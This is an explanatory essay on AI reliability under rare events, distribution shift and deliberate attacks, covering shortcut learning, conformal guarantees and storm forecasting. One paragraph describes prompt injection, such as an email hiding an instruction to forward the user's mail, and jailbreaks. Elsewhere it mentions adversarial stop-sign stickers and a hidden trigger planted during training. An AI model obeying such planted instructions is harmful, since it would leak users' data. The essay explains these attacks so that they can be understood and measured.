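# Whether AI systems can respond reliably to rare events and deliberate attacks, and how to word claims about it

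## What it means for an AI system to be reliable

Engineers have long judged the reliability of brakes, pacemakers and railway signals by asking how often a device will do its job, in which conditions and for how long. They answer with test records and failure rates. The same questions apply to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which now read medical scans, steer cars, answer customers and carry out tasks on the web. Governments, standards bodies and companies often answer them in a single sentence, such as "AI systems cannot respond reliably to rare events or deliberate attacks."

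Whether the claim "AI systems cannot respond reliably to rare events and deliberate attacks" is true depends on what its terms mean. "AI systems" might mean a spam filter, a chatbot, or a car in which a camera, a radar and a human driver back one another up. "Reliably" might mean most of the time, or with only one failure in a billion hours. A "rare event" might be something that seldom happens, or something missing from the data the system learned from. "Deliberate attacks" range from an amateur's attempts to those of a state laboratory with a copy of the software. "Cannot" might describe the products on sale in a particular year, or what is possible at all. If "reliably" means without ever failing, the claim is true of AI and of everything else people have built. If it means more often than not, the claim is false, since a decent spam filter stops most deliberate attempts to get past it.

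An absolute claim, such as "AI cannot" or "the system never", states no exceptions, conditions or date, and one counterexample refutes it. A qualified claim states the system, conditions, measure, date and strength of evidence it depends on. A committee of the US National Academies came close to a qualified claim in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). It found that the machine-learning components of the time did not meet the standards for safety-critical systems. The statistics behind them "discount rare events", and the components come with no guarantee of steady performance in every condition they may meet. The committee limited its finding to components rather than whole systems, named the standards they miss, said that steady performance was not guaranteed rather than impossible, and dated its knowledge to the end of 2024.

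### Learning from examples

Nearly all current AI systems use machine learning. One example is a road-sign reader, the part of a car that turns camera images into reports such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". A programmer could try to write its rules by hand, such as looking for a red patch and counting its sides. With machine learning, engineers collect photographs of signs, label each with the right answer, and leave the rules to a training program. The program starts with a large set of numbers, called weights, which are often random. It runs a photograph through them, compares the result with the label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains that chatbots are made in a similar way. Developers first train a model to predict the next word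 in an enormous body of text, then adjust it using a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want.

A conventional component has a written specification that an inspector can check the design against. For a learned component, as the National Academies point out, the training examples are the specification. A model trained on photographs of stop signs contains no written definition of a stop sign, and many different rules fit the same photographs. Models that identify stop signs by the red octagon, the letters, or the kind of junction where the signs usually stand may all score equally well until a stop sign appears somewhere unusual. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) describes medical image classifiers that take similar shortcuts, relying on non-medical information in the images. Developers usually discover the shortcut only after the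 model starts misclassifying images.

Engineers therefore use tests to infer how a system will behave in new situations. Rescorla argues that nobody can reliably predict what a model will do with a new input, even one very similar to its training examples, and that many models respond differently to the same input on different occasions. This is a fair warning about any single output, but tests can still show how a model performs across many outputs, much as trials do for drugs. Taking up an argument that the philosopher Alex John London made in 2019, Ratti and Zuchowski observe that doctors rely on drugs whose mechanisms remain obscure because clinical trials have established how well the drugs work. The success rate found in a trial applies to the patients and doses tested.

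Another route is formal verification, in which researchers prove mathematically that a network keeps some property for every input in a given range. The National Academies list making these methods work at larger scale as an open research problem. A proof also requires an exact statement of the property, and nobody has defined exactly, in pixels, what makes something a stop sign.

### Reliability, accuracy, capability and safety

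Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required, under stated conditions, over a stated number of uses or length of time. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) quotes a similar definition from an international standard, the ability to perform as required, without failure, "for a given time interval, under given conditions". The probability depends on the requirement, the conditions, and the number of uses or length of time. Suppose a sign reader gets 99.9% of signs right in daylight and its errors are independent. Its reliability is 99.9% over one sign but about 37% over a thousand, because the probability of making no errors is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰.

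According to Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, such a probability presupposes a clear notion of failure, a known mix of demands on the system, and a bounded set of operating conditions. An engineer can define all three for a sign reader, at least roughly. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none is yet well defined for an AI agent, which is software that pursues a goal by taking actions such as browsing, buying or editing files. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route. It may encounter web pages and tools that no designer listed, and the software around it keeps changing. Standards bodies are working on measurement, and the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Reliability assessment of AI systems* includes a statistical procedure. A reliability figure can be very informative for a named system on a defined task, but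 would still be meaningless for "AI systems" in general.

Accuracy on a test set is the share of correct answers on a fixed set of examples that developers kept out of training. It estimates reliability only to the extent that those examples resemble real use, so NIST asks for test sets that represent the expected conditions. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, note the common assumption that training and test examples come from the same underlying distribution. Where that holds, a good test score is evidence only about that distribution. They add that an average is little help to a patient who wants to know whether their own diagnosis is right.

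High accuracy may also fall far short of the requirement. The National Academies cite a best score of 97.0% on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, and compare it with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, which allows an error rate of one in a billion. Their solution was to engineer the whole system, adding radar, laser sensors and fault detection, so that it reaches a failure rate its learned component cannot reach alone.

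Capability is what a system can do at its best, and it can be much higher than reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The paper used six runs per question to calculate how a model would do on 16 tries at a group, four at each variant. Capability was how often it would get at least one try right, and reliability was how often it would get all 16 right.

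| Model | Right on a single try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100.0% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100.0% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The four models score nearly the same in the middle column but differ widely in the last, which shows reliability over a stated number of uses. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, its 97.8% success rate would give it only about a 70% chance of being right on all 16 tries. The measured figure is 92.4% because its errors are concentrated on a few questions. Across all 18 models in the study, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right. These figures probably overstate errors in ordinary use, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions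 that at least one model had already got wrong. Individual human raters answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues found a similar gap in agents. Across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability. They call this combined score "reliability" and designed it to be independent of how often an agent succeeds. One component is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p* is an agent's success rate over repeated runs of the same task. An agent that always fails gets the maximum score on this component. A high score of this kind shows that a system behaves steadily, but a success rate is also needed to show that it does what is required.

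Safety is about whether failures cause harm. The National Academies treat safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and reject the idea that a system is simply safe or unsafe. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents with the same 80% accuracy. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents, so an office would not treat them as interchangeable.

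A system can be reliable but unsafe if its designers required the wrong behaviour. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of safety research priorities, separates specification (defining the desired behaviour), validation (checking that this behaviour meets people's needs) and verification (checking that the system meets the specification). For example, a sign reader that always reports the posted speed limit passes verification. If it is used in a car that drives at the posted limit in thick fog, the fault lies in the specification.

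### Snow, an overturned lorry and a doctored sign

The training distribution is the mix of situations represented in the data a model learned from. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Suppose the sign reader's developers took all their photographs in Arizona, and the manufacturer then sells the car in northern Norway, where snow clings to the signs for months. Distribution shift can also happen when the world changes and the system stays the same. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a model that recognises COVID-19 by its symptoms and loses accuracy as the virus mutates and the symptoms change.

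Now suppose a lorry has overturned at a junction and hides half of a stop sign. This is a rare event, a situation that seldom occurs in use, whether or not it appeared in training. Finally, suppose someone has put stickers on a stop sign, after testing patterns on a copy of the software, so that the car reads it as a speed limit. The altered sign is an adversarial input, which is an input someone chooses to make a system fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists stop signs misread as speed-limit signs among the well-known cases.

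The snow is an example of something missing from the training data, the overturned lorry of a rare event, and the stickers of a deliberate attack. An input can have one of these properties or several at once. Overturned lorries are rare on every road, but developers can stage or simulate them, which puts them inside the training distribution. Snow is common in a Norwegian winter but lies outside the training distribution of a system trained in Arizona. Stickers with a known pattern may also be in the training data, if the developers added them as a defence. A splash of mud might cause the same misreading as a sticker, but an attacker can look for the spot where a sticker will do the most damage.

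Even "outside the training data" is a matter of degree. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues counts data as out-of-distribution if it was collected at a different time from the training data, and possibly under different conditions. Taken literally, this definition covers almost everything a system processes after its release, including the cases it handles well.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs change, whether by accident or by design. Singapore AISI also uses the word for both unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to cause failure. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy under a disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1, and they don't study attacks. Most of the models they tested handled faulty tools well, but many did worse when a user's request was merely reworded. A finding that a system "is robust" therefore applies to the changes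 the researchers tested, and may not extend to others, even ones that look milder.

### Average case and worst case

Average-case performance is how well a system does over typical inputs, and worst-case performance is how well it does on the most damaging input allowed. The figures below are invented to show how much the two can differ for one system that reads signs.

| Situation | Share of signs met | Read correctly |
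|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| Snow on the sign | 4.9% | 95.0% |
| Overturned lorry in front | 0.1% | 60.0% |
| Average over these situations | 100% | 99.6% |
| Most damaging permitted stickers | the attacker decides | 20.0% |

The average weights each situation by how often it occurs, so it comes to about 99.6% (0.95 × 99.9 + 0.049 × 95 + 0.001 × 60). It would still round to 99.6% if the system misread every sign behind an overturned lorry. A system can therefore have a good average and still fail completely in a rare situation.

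The last row is calculated differently. For each sign, a tester looks for the permitted sticker pattern that most disrupts the system's reading, and counts the sign as correct only if the system still reads it correctly. The 20% means that for 80 signs in 100, some permitted pattern causes a misreading. The calculation ignores how often such patterns occur, because an attacker who has found one can use it every time.

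A worst-case figure depends heavily on what the attacker is permitted to do. An attacker who may replace the whole sign with a genuine speed-limit sign will fool any reader, including human drivers. The figure therefore needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, can change, can spend and wants. The figure also depends on whether the tester acted as an adaptive attacker, who studies a defence and changes approach in response, or only reused old attacks.

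Attacks on language models mostly use words. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or document. An email might contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's other mail. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. Singapore AISI cite a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI systems in production. They also report that developers have greatly increased the effort it takes to break their safeguards. Both findings are relevant to claims that use the word "cannot", though a count of successes is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

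The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker succeeds. Whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios can greatly change the result. An attacker who makes 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds once in each has a success rate of 1% by attempts and 100% by scenarios. The rate also depends on when it was measured. The International AI Safety Report (2025) found that success rates for prompt injection had declined over time as training methods improved.

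## What happens when conditions differ from the training data

The developers of the sign reader trained in Arizona can measure how often it misreads Arizona signs. A buyer in northern Norway needs to know how often it will misread signs there, and can't determine that from the Arizona error rate alone.

Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution of cases the model meets in use. Each case has an input X, such as a photograph, and a correct answer Y. The model's answer is f(X). The two expected errors are:

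- err(P) = the probability that f(X) ≠ Y when cases come from P
- err(Q) = the probability that f(X) ≠ Y when cases come from Q

A held-out test set from Arizona estimates err(P). If snow-covered signs never occur under P, a model could misread every one of them and still have an err(P) of zero. If Q contains only snow-covered signs, that model's err(Q) is 100%. A low err(P) therefore sets no upper bound on err(Q) without an assumption about how far P and Q differ, or about how the model behaves on the cases they don't share.

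Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, turn this argument into a theorem. They construct two models that differ only in the weight they give to one feature, which is always zero in the test data. The models answer every test case identically, so accuracy and every other score calculated from their answers must match. Once the feature takes other values in use, one of the models starts making mistakes. A hidden trigger that an attacker planted during training would work this way, and so would a sensor channel that becomes active only under stress. Shakhovska and her co-authors conclude that auditors have to look inside a model to catch such a fault before release. But their theorem covers only tests on data from P. If the feature were snow, an auditor with photographs of snowy signs could detect the difference from the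 answers alone.

More often, the training data contain the difficult cases but in different proportions from those in use. Suppose a model gets 99.8% of common cases right and only 20% of the cases in one subgroup. If the subgroup makes up a share s of all cases, then:

accuracy = (1 − s) × 99.8% + s × 20%

The same model is 99.0% accurate when the subgroup makes up 1% of cases and about 76% accurate when it makes up 30%. A test set of 1,000 cases with the original mix would contain about ten from the subgroup, and these would account for eight of the ten or so errors.

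In this example, the training mix limits how much the error can grow. If no kind of case is more than k times as common under Q as under P, then err(Q) is at most k × err(P). The subgroup above became 30 times as common, so the rule caps the error at about 30%, and the actual error is 24%. For snow that never appeared in the training data, k is infinite and there is no cap. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) applies this rule to models that learn a new task from examples in a prompt. It also describes a trade-off in which giving unusual tasks more weight in training improves performance on them but harms performance on typical ones.

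### Changes in inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

The probability that an input X occurs with the correct answer Y is P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X). P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X) describes how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. A stop sign looks different in the dark, but the correct label for it is the same.

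In label shift, outcomes become more or less common, but each one looks the same as before. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes an eye-screening model whose test set contained about 21% normal cases. In the clinic where its developers tried it, 51% were normal. A threshold tuned to a mostly diseased population will flag too many healthy eyes.

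In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outputs changes, as when COVID-19 stopped producing the symptoms a model had learned to look for. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls this perhaps the hardest of the three kinds of shift to adapt to, because that relation, P(Y | X), is what a model tries to estimate.

Several shifts can happen together, and performance may also drop for other reasons. On internal tests, the eye-screening model had an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, and guessing gives 0.5. In the clinic, the model's accuracy was 64.7%, but this figure is not directly comparable with AUC and comes from only 68 cases. The developers also attributed much of the gap to a flaw in the original test, in which photographs of the same patient could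 appear in both the training and the test data. When they kept patients separate, AUC fell from 0.976 to 0.934, and a score that depends on the chosen threshold fell from 0.931 to 0.623.

Which assumptions would make a guarantee possible? *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) points out that with none at all about the kind of shift, meaningful prediction on the new data is not feasible. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, present the best-known bound, due to Shai Ben-David and colleagues. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is:

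err(Q) ≤ err(P) + ½d + λ

The term d measures how well rules of the kind the model uses could tell the old inputs from the new ones, and engineers can estimate it from unlabelled photographs. The term λ is the lowest combined error on P and Q that any single rule of that kind can achieve. Estimating λ requires correct answers from the new conditions, which developers often lack. They can't avoid this problem by assuming that the relation between inputs and answers is unchanged. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) describes a result by Ben-David and colleagues showing that this assumption is not enough for adapting a model with unlabelled data, even when the old and new inputs are similarly distributed.

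Newer bounds replace λ with something measurable but have other limitations. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, note that where Q contains inputs that P never produces, the old relation at those inputs is mathematically arbitrary. They match each new input to nearby old ones and compare the answers, which gives a bound that engineers can estimate from labelled samples of both distributions. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, bound a smoothed measure of error by err(P) + ρL, where ρ limits how far the inputs have moved and L limits how fast the error can grow as an input changes. Their guarantee also depends on the assumption that the relation between inputs and answers is unchanged, and it can be very loose. With an error of 1% under P, ρ = 0.1 and L = 2, the bound guarantees only that the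 error under Q will not exceed 21%.

### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a cue that works in the training data but has no lasting connection with the right answer. For example, a model might identify stop signs by the kind of junction where they usually stand.

In *Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in three public collections of ear photographs from Chile, Ohio and Türkiye. Doctors diagnose middle-ear disease by looking at the eardrum. The researchers covered the eardrum in every image with a black ellipse, leaving little more than the corners, and trained four types of network to separate normal ears from abnormal ones. A network that relied on medical evidence should have done little better than guessing on these images.

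| Source of training images | AUC on the same source, eardrum covered | AUC on the other two sources, eardrum covered |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 0.93–0.97 | 0.45–0.76 |
| Ohio | 0.91–0.95 | 0.33–0.54 |
| Türkiye | 0.45–0.59 | 0.28–0.66 |

The networks trained on the Chilean and Ohio images could classify ears that were barely visible, probably by using skin and lighting at the edges of the picture. The Turkish collection seems to have contained fewer such cues. Near-duplicates also inflated the Chilean scores, because 52% of the test images had a close copy in the training set.

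Testing on a second hospital's data would not necessarily have revealed the problem. Xu and colleagues built a much simpler model that used one number per image, the variation in colour saturation. After training on images from Chile, it scored 0.89 there and 0.87 in Ohio. Only the Turkish images, where it scored 0.66, revealed the problem. An external test reveals a shortcut only if the cue the model relies on is missing or different in the new data.

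The masking experiment shows that a shortcut was available, but not that a network given the whole image would use it. An older experiment, reported in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), comes closer to showing this. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images, and ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. The pneumonia model trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from them and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

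The researchers then assembled training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the model did about as well on the Indiana data as on data from the hospitals it was trained on. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the model's score rose on data from the training hospitals and fell on the Indiana data. These networks are now outdated, but the design is still a good way to show that a particular cue causes the drop in performance.

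The drop in performance varies widely. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies, all of which found lower performance on outside data. In one, the share of healthy patients that the model correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70% when it was tested on an older group of trauma patients. In another, accuracy across different hospitals fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%, and the reviewers suggest that high-quality training data from many centres had limited the drop.

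### Better models usually lose less

Models that do better on ordinary tests also tend to do better on data that differs from their training data. Researchers call this "accuracy on the line", after the title of a 2021 paper by John Miller and colleagues. Plotting one accuracy against the other gives roughly a straight line. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found the same correlation in image classifiers exposed to gradually increasing disturbances. Larger models lost less accuracy, but this advantage disappeared after adjusting for their higher accuracy on undisturbed images. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats the pattern as so well established in language models that it subtracts the effect before looking for anything else.

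Much of the evidence comes from variants of ImageNet, the benchmark of labelled photographs. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) describes several: ImageNet-V2 is a new test set collected by the original method, ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and sculptures of the same objects, and ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that a standard classifier mislabels. All three date from 2021 or earlier and are now mainly of historical interest as measures of the best systems, but they still show clearly where the straight-line relationship breaks down.

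*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) gives results for CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model trained on a wide variety of captioned images from the web. The table shows CLIP's accuracy before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples, in this case ImageNet itself).

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 68.4% | 61.9% | 77.6% | 50.1% |
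| After ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 70.6% | 65.6% | 36.6% |
| After fine-tuning with the WiSE-FT method | 82.5% | 73.1% | 75.1% | 47.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet and on its close copy, but lowered it by 12 to 14 points on the art and the hard photographs. The broadly trained original got half of the photographs in ImageNet-A right, so variety in training had already removed many of the failures the set was built to expose. WiSE-FT kept most of that benefit. A developer who adapts a general model to one hospital or one country may therefore make it less robust without seeing any change in the local test score that would reveal this. Models with similar scores on familiar data can also perform very differently on new data. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, nine networks for detecting heart murmurs scored between about 0.82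 and 0.90 on their home data, but their scores diverged sharply on recordings from elsewhere.

Current models still lose accuracy on less familiar material, but the best now start from a high level. *AdaLoop* (October 2026) tested leading models on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, including counting points, completing jigsaws and folding shapes. GPT-6 Astra got 92.6% right on the standard version and 80.6% on the out-of-distribution version. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 87.6% to 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.3% to 48.7%, so the stronger models also kept a larger share of their accuracy. None of the models had trained on the benchmark, so "out-of-distribution" describes how its designers divided the puzzles, not what the models had seen in training, which outsiders rarely know.

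### Humanity's First Exam

The exam that Kelly and colleagues published in November 2026 also shows how much a small change to an easy question can matter. Its questions come in groups of four variants, which differ in names, wording or layout but need the same reasoning. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when a group counted as correct only if all 16 tries at it were right.

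Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on just one of the four question variants. It was unusual for a model to fail a whole group, as one that lacked the ability altogether would tend to do. Different models often failed the same variant. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. The models got it wrong in 78 of 108 runs, compared with 11 errors on the other three variants combined. Reviewers had checked that this variant followed the same logic as the others and had a clear answer.

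Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. More reasoning helped little with vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its score for getting everything in a group right rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or accepted a false premise. This looks much like shortcut learning, with the familiar wording as the cue.

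People did best on the visual questions and worst on the logical and mathematical ones, the opposite of the models' pattern. An office worker's sense of what is easy is therefore a poor guide to where a model will make mistakes.

These failures are also quickly becoming less common. Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions between May and July 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 answered every question correctly in 49.7% of groups, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so in 73.7%. GPT-6 Astra reached 83.4% and GPT-6.2 Astra 92.4%. A claim that AI "cannot" handle slightly altered questions would have needed revising within months.

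### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to answer

A system that recognises an unfamiliar case can abstain, meaning it declines to answer and passes the case to a person or a backup. The simplest method uses the model's confidence. A classifier typically divides 100% probability among the labels it knows, and engineers can make it abstain whenever the highest probability falls below a threshold. But a model may be confidently wrong about something it has never seen, because the probabilities have to add up to 100% even when none of the labels fits. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) calls such errors silent failures, and tests methods for catching them on blurred, redrawn and unusually difficult images.

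Other detectors compare a new input with the training data. A network turns each image into a long list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists, and the detector flags an image whose list is far from all the stored ones. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses this idea to predict errors. Its method beat rivals on new photographs and on artificially corrupted ones, but according to the paper, the difficult images of ImageNet-A show the limits of methods that depend on training data. Engineers can also check whether a whole batch of data has shifted by training a second model to tell old data from new. If it can do so easily, conditions have changed. Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025) used this check on wildfire records under different climates in *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*.

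However, a system can still handle unfamiliar input correctly. The Arizona sign reader may correctly read a Norwegian sign in an unfamiliar typeface. Many questions in Humanity's First Exam, by contrast, look ordinary, but language models declined on their own to give a definite answer in only 4% of their wrong responses.

Abstention also leaves cases that must be handled another way. Suppose the model from the earlier example, where the difficult subgroup makes up 30% of cases, gets a detector that flags 90% of the subgroup and wrongly flags 5% of the common cases. The model now answers about 70% of cases and gets 96% of those right, up from 76% with no detector. A clinic can send the other 30% to a doctor, but a moving car needs a safe way to continue or stop. In a real test, Shakhovska and colleagues reduced error by 28% with a monitor that did not need the correct answers for the new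 data. An error rate after abstention is hard to judge without knowing the share of cases the system declined.

### Why conformal guarantees lapse

Conformal prediction uses a model's confidence to produce a set of possible answers, with a statistical guarantee that the set contains the correct one at least, say, 90% of the time.

Suppose the engineers set aside 999 labelled photographs that the sign reader did not train on. For each one they calculate a score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label, so that a high score means the model did badly. They use the 900th smallest score as the threshold. For a new photograph, the system lists every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. A clear image might produce only "stop", while a murky one might produce "stop" and "speed limit 50", and the car can slow down in response.

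The 90% comes from where the new photograph's score ranks among the calibration scores. If the photograph comes from the same distribution as the 999 calibration photographs, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. When it is, the set contains the correct label. The argument works for any model, good or bad, and makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but it requires the new photograph to be statistically interchangeable with the calibration photographs.

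Snow breaks that requirement. If snowy signs get higher scores than the calibration photographs did, the new score is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, and the set omits the correct label more often than the guarantee allows. In the subgroup example, suppose the sets contain the correct answer for 90.9% of common cases and for none of the subgroup. If the subgroup grows from 1% to 30% of cases, overall coverage falls from the promised 90% to about 64%, and the system's output may not reveal the change.

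The example also shows that a valid 90% guarantee can leave one group with no protection, because the guarantee is an average over everyone. Checking coverage in advance would not distinguish the two models in Shakhovska and colleagues' theorem, because they behave identically on the calibration data. Engineers can restore the guarantee by recalibrating on labelled examples from the new conditions. If only the inputs have changed, they can instead give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new cases. Reweighting cannot help with snow if none of the 999 photographs contains any, so somebody would have to photograph the signs in Norway in winter and label them.

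## How AI systems behave in rare situations

The Arizona sign reader misreads snowy signs because its developers never trained it on any. In the case of the overturned lorry, the developers may have a few photographs to train on, but the system may still handle overturned lorries badly because of what its training rewards.

### Why training on average error neglects rare events

Training reduces a model's average loss, where the loss is a number for how bad each answer is. If a rare event makes up a share ε of all cases, then:

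average loss = (1 − ε) × loss on ordinary cases + ε × loss on the rare event

If a rare event has probability ε and no answer can have a loss above M, the event adds at most ε × M to the average loss. Suppose a misread sign has a loss of 1, a correct reading has a loss of 0, and one sign in a million stands behind an overturned lorry. Misreading all of those signs adds only 0.000001 to a model's average loss. Reading one more ordinary sign correctly in every 100,000 would reduce the average by ten times as much.

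The rarity of a case matters most when fixing it causes errors in ordinary cases. Suppose engineers could fix the lorry problem by making the model more cautious about half-hidden signs, but this caused one extra mistake in every 10,000 ordinary readings. Per million signs, the change would remove one error and add about a hundred. Training to minimise average error won't produce this change unless the engineers count an error behind a lorry as more than 100 times as bad as any other. The model may also have no examples to learn from, since a random sample of a million photographs has a 37% chance of containing no overturned lorry.

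In *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025) study the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio, which people need most during natural disasters. They consider events that are rare, disruptive and unanticipated, and that call for very different actions from normal operation. They prove that, for a given loss function, such an event's contribution to the average loss shrinks to zero in proportion to its probability. Minimising the average loss therefore does not particularly favour systems that are prepared for these events.

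According to the paper, engineers can give rare events more weight, but only if the training data contain them. They can also generate artificial examples, but Matthiesen and colleagues call this "a futile endeavour" for events that nobody has thought of. The remaining option is a system that keeps learning while it operates. After a disaster, a network that does this would have to try new settings to find out what still works, and a bad trial could cut off communications during a rescue. Learning causes rather than correlations might reduce the number of trials. Matthiesen and colleagues conclude that the most extreme events probably require something beyond machine learning.

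The proof is correct, but it doesn't fully support this conclusion. It concerns the size of one term in a sum, and even a small term can be minimized. If a model can get the rare case right without doing worse on the ordinary ones, it must do so to reach the lowest possible average, however small ε is. Performance on rare events suffers when improving it would worsen performance on common ones, when the data contain no examples of them, or when training stops before such small gains have had any effect.

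A model may also handle a situation that its training never rewarded, because it learned the necessary skill from common cases. Matthiesen and colleagues concede that suitably trained language models might cope with a large class of disruptive events, and that statistical learning theory doesn't explain well how these models handle unfamiliar input. They reply that the models lack human ingenuity and common sense. They base this claim on a 2021 book and a 2024 article, so it describes the AI of a particular period and doesn't follow from the theorem.

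If nobody can describe an event when a system is being designed, nobody can write a conventional rule for it either. This leaves only the narrower claim that good average performance gives no assurance about events that nobody anticipated. Kroll and Berzins (2022) reach a similar view about testing in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, because no practical data set can cover everything that might happen in an open physical environment.

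### What developers can do about rare events

Extra weighting is the most direct remedy. If engineers multiply the loss on lorry photographs by 1,000, the cautious model in the example above becomes the better one. But with only three such photographs, a heavily weighted model may simply memorise those three lorries. The extra weight can also harm performance on typical cases, the trade-off described in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*

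Developers can use simulation to produce more examples of rare events, such as thousands of overturned lorries seen from different angles and in different light. They can't deliberately simulate events they haven't imagined, but this matters little for self-driving cars, because driving manuals already cover many of the rare situations these cars handle badly. Lack of realism is a more practical problem. If simulated floodwater reflects light differently from real floodwater, a model trained on the simulation may not recognise a real flood.

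A third remedy is to train the model broadly, in the hope that its general knowledge will transfer to rare situations. A model that has seen many half-hidden objects may understand a stop sign half hidden by an overturned lorry, even if it never saw such a scene in training. Developers usually can't tell in advance which rare situations broad training will cover.

Engineers can add a fallback rule that makes the system slow down, stop or call a person when something looks wrong, even if it hasn't identified the event.

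### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting is a good test of how far an AI system's knowledge transfers to rare situations, because researchers can compare AI forecasts with decades of observations and with physics-based models. A physics-based model calculates future weather from equations for air, heat and moisture, which still apply in a storm stronger than any on record. An AI weather model learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another.

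In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) simulated rare events by removing strong tropical cyclones from the training data of an AI model called FourCastNet. They trained several versions of the model on global weather from 1979 to 2015. One version received all the data. Another received the data without any Category 3 to 5 cyclones, which have sustained winds of at least 111 miles per hour. The data for other versions excluded these storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The researchers then tested every version on Category 5 cyclones, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

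All the versions forecast global weather about equally well, so their overall scores did not reveal how they handled strong storms. The version trained without any strong storms could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately from what it had learned about weaker ones. But the versions trained without strong storms in one ocean could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. For the sign reader, this suggests that training on overturned lorries in Spain might prepare it for overturned lorries in Norway, while training on parked vans might not.

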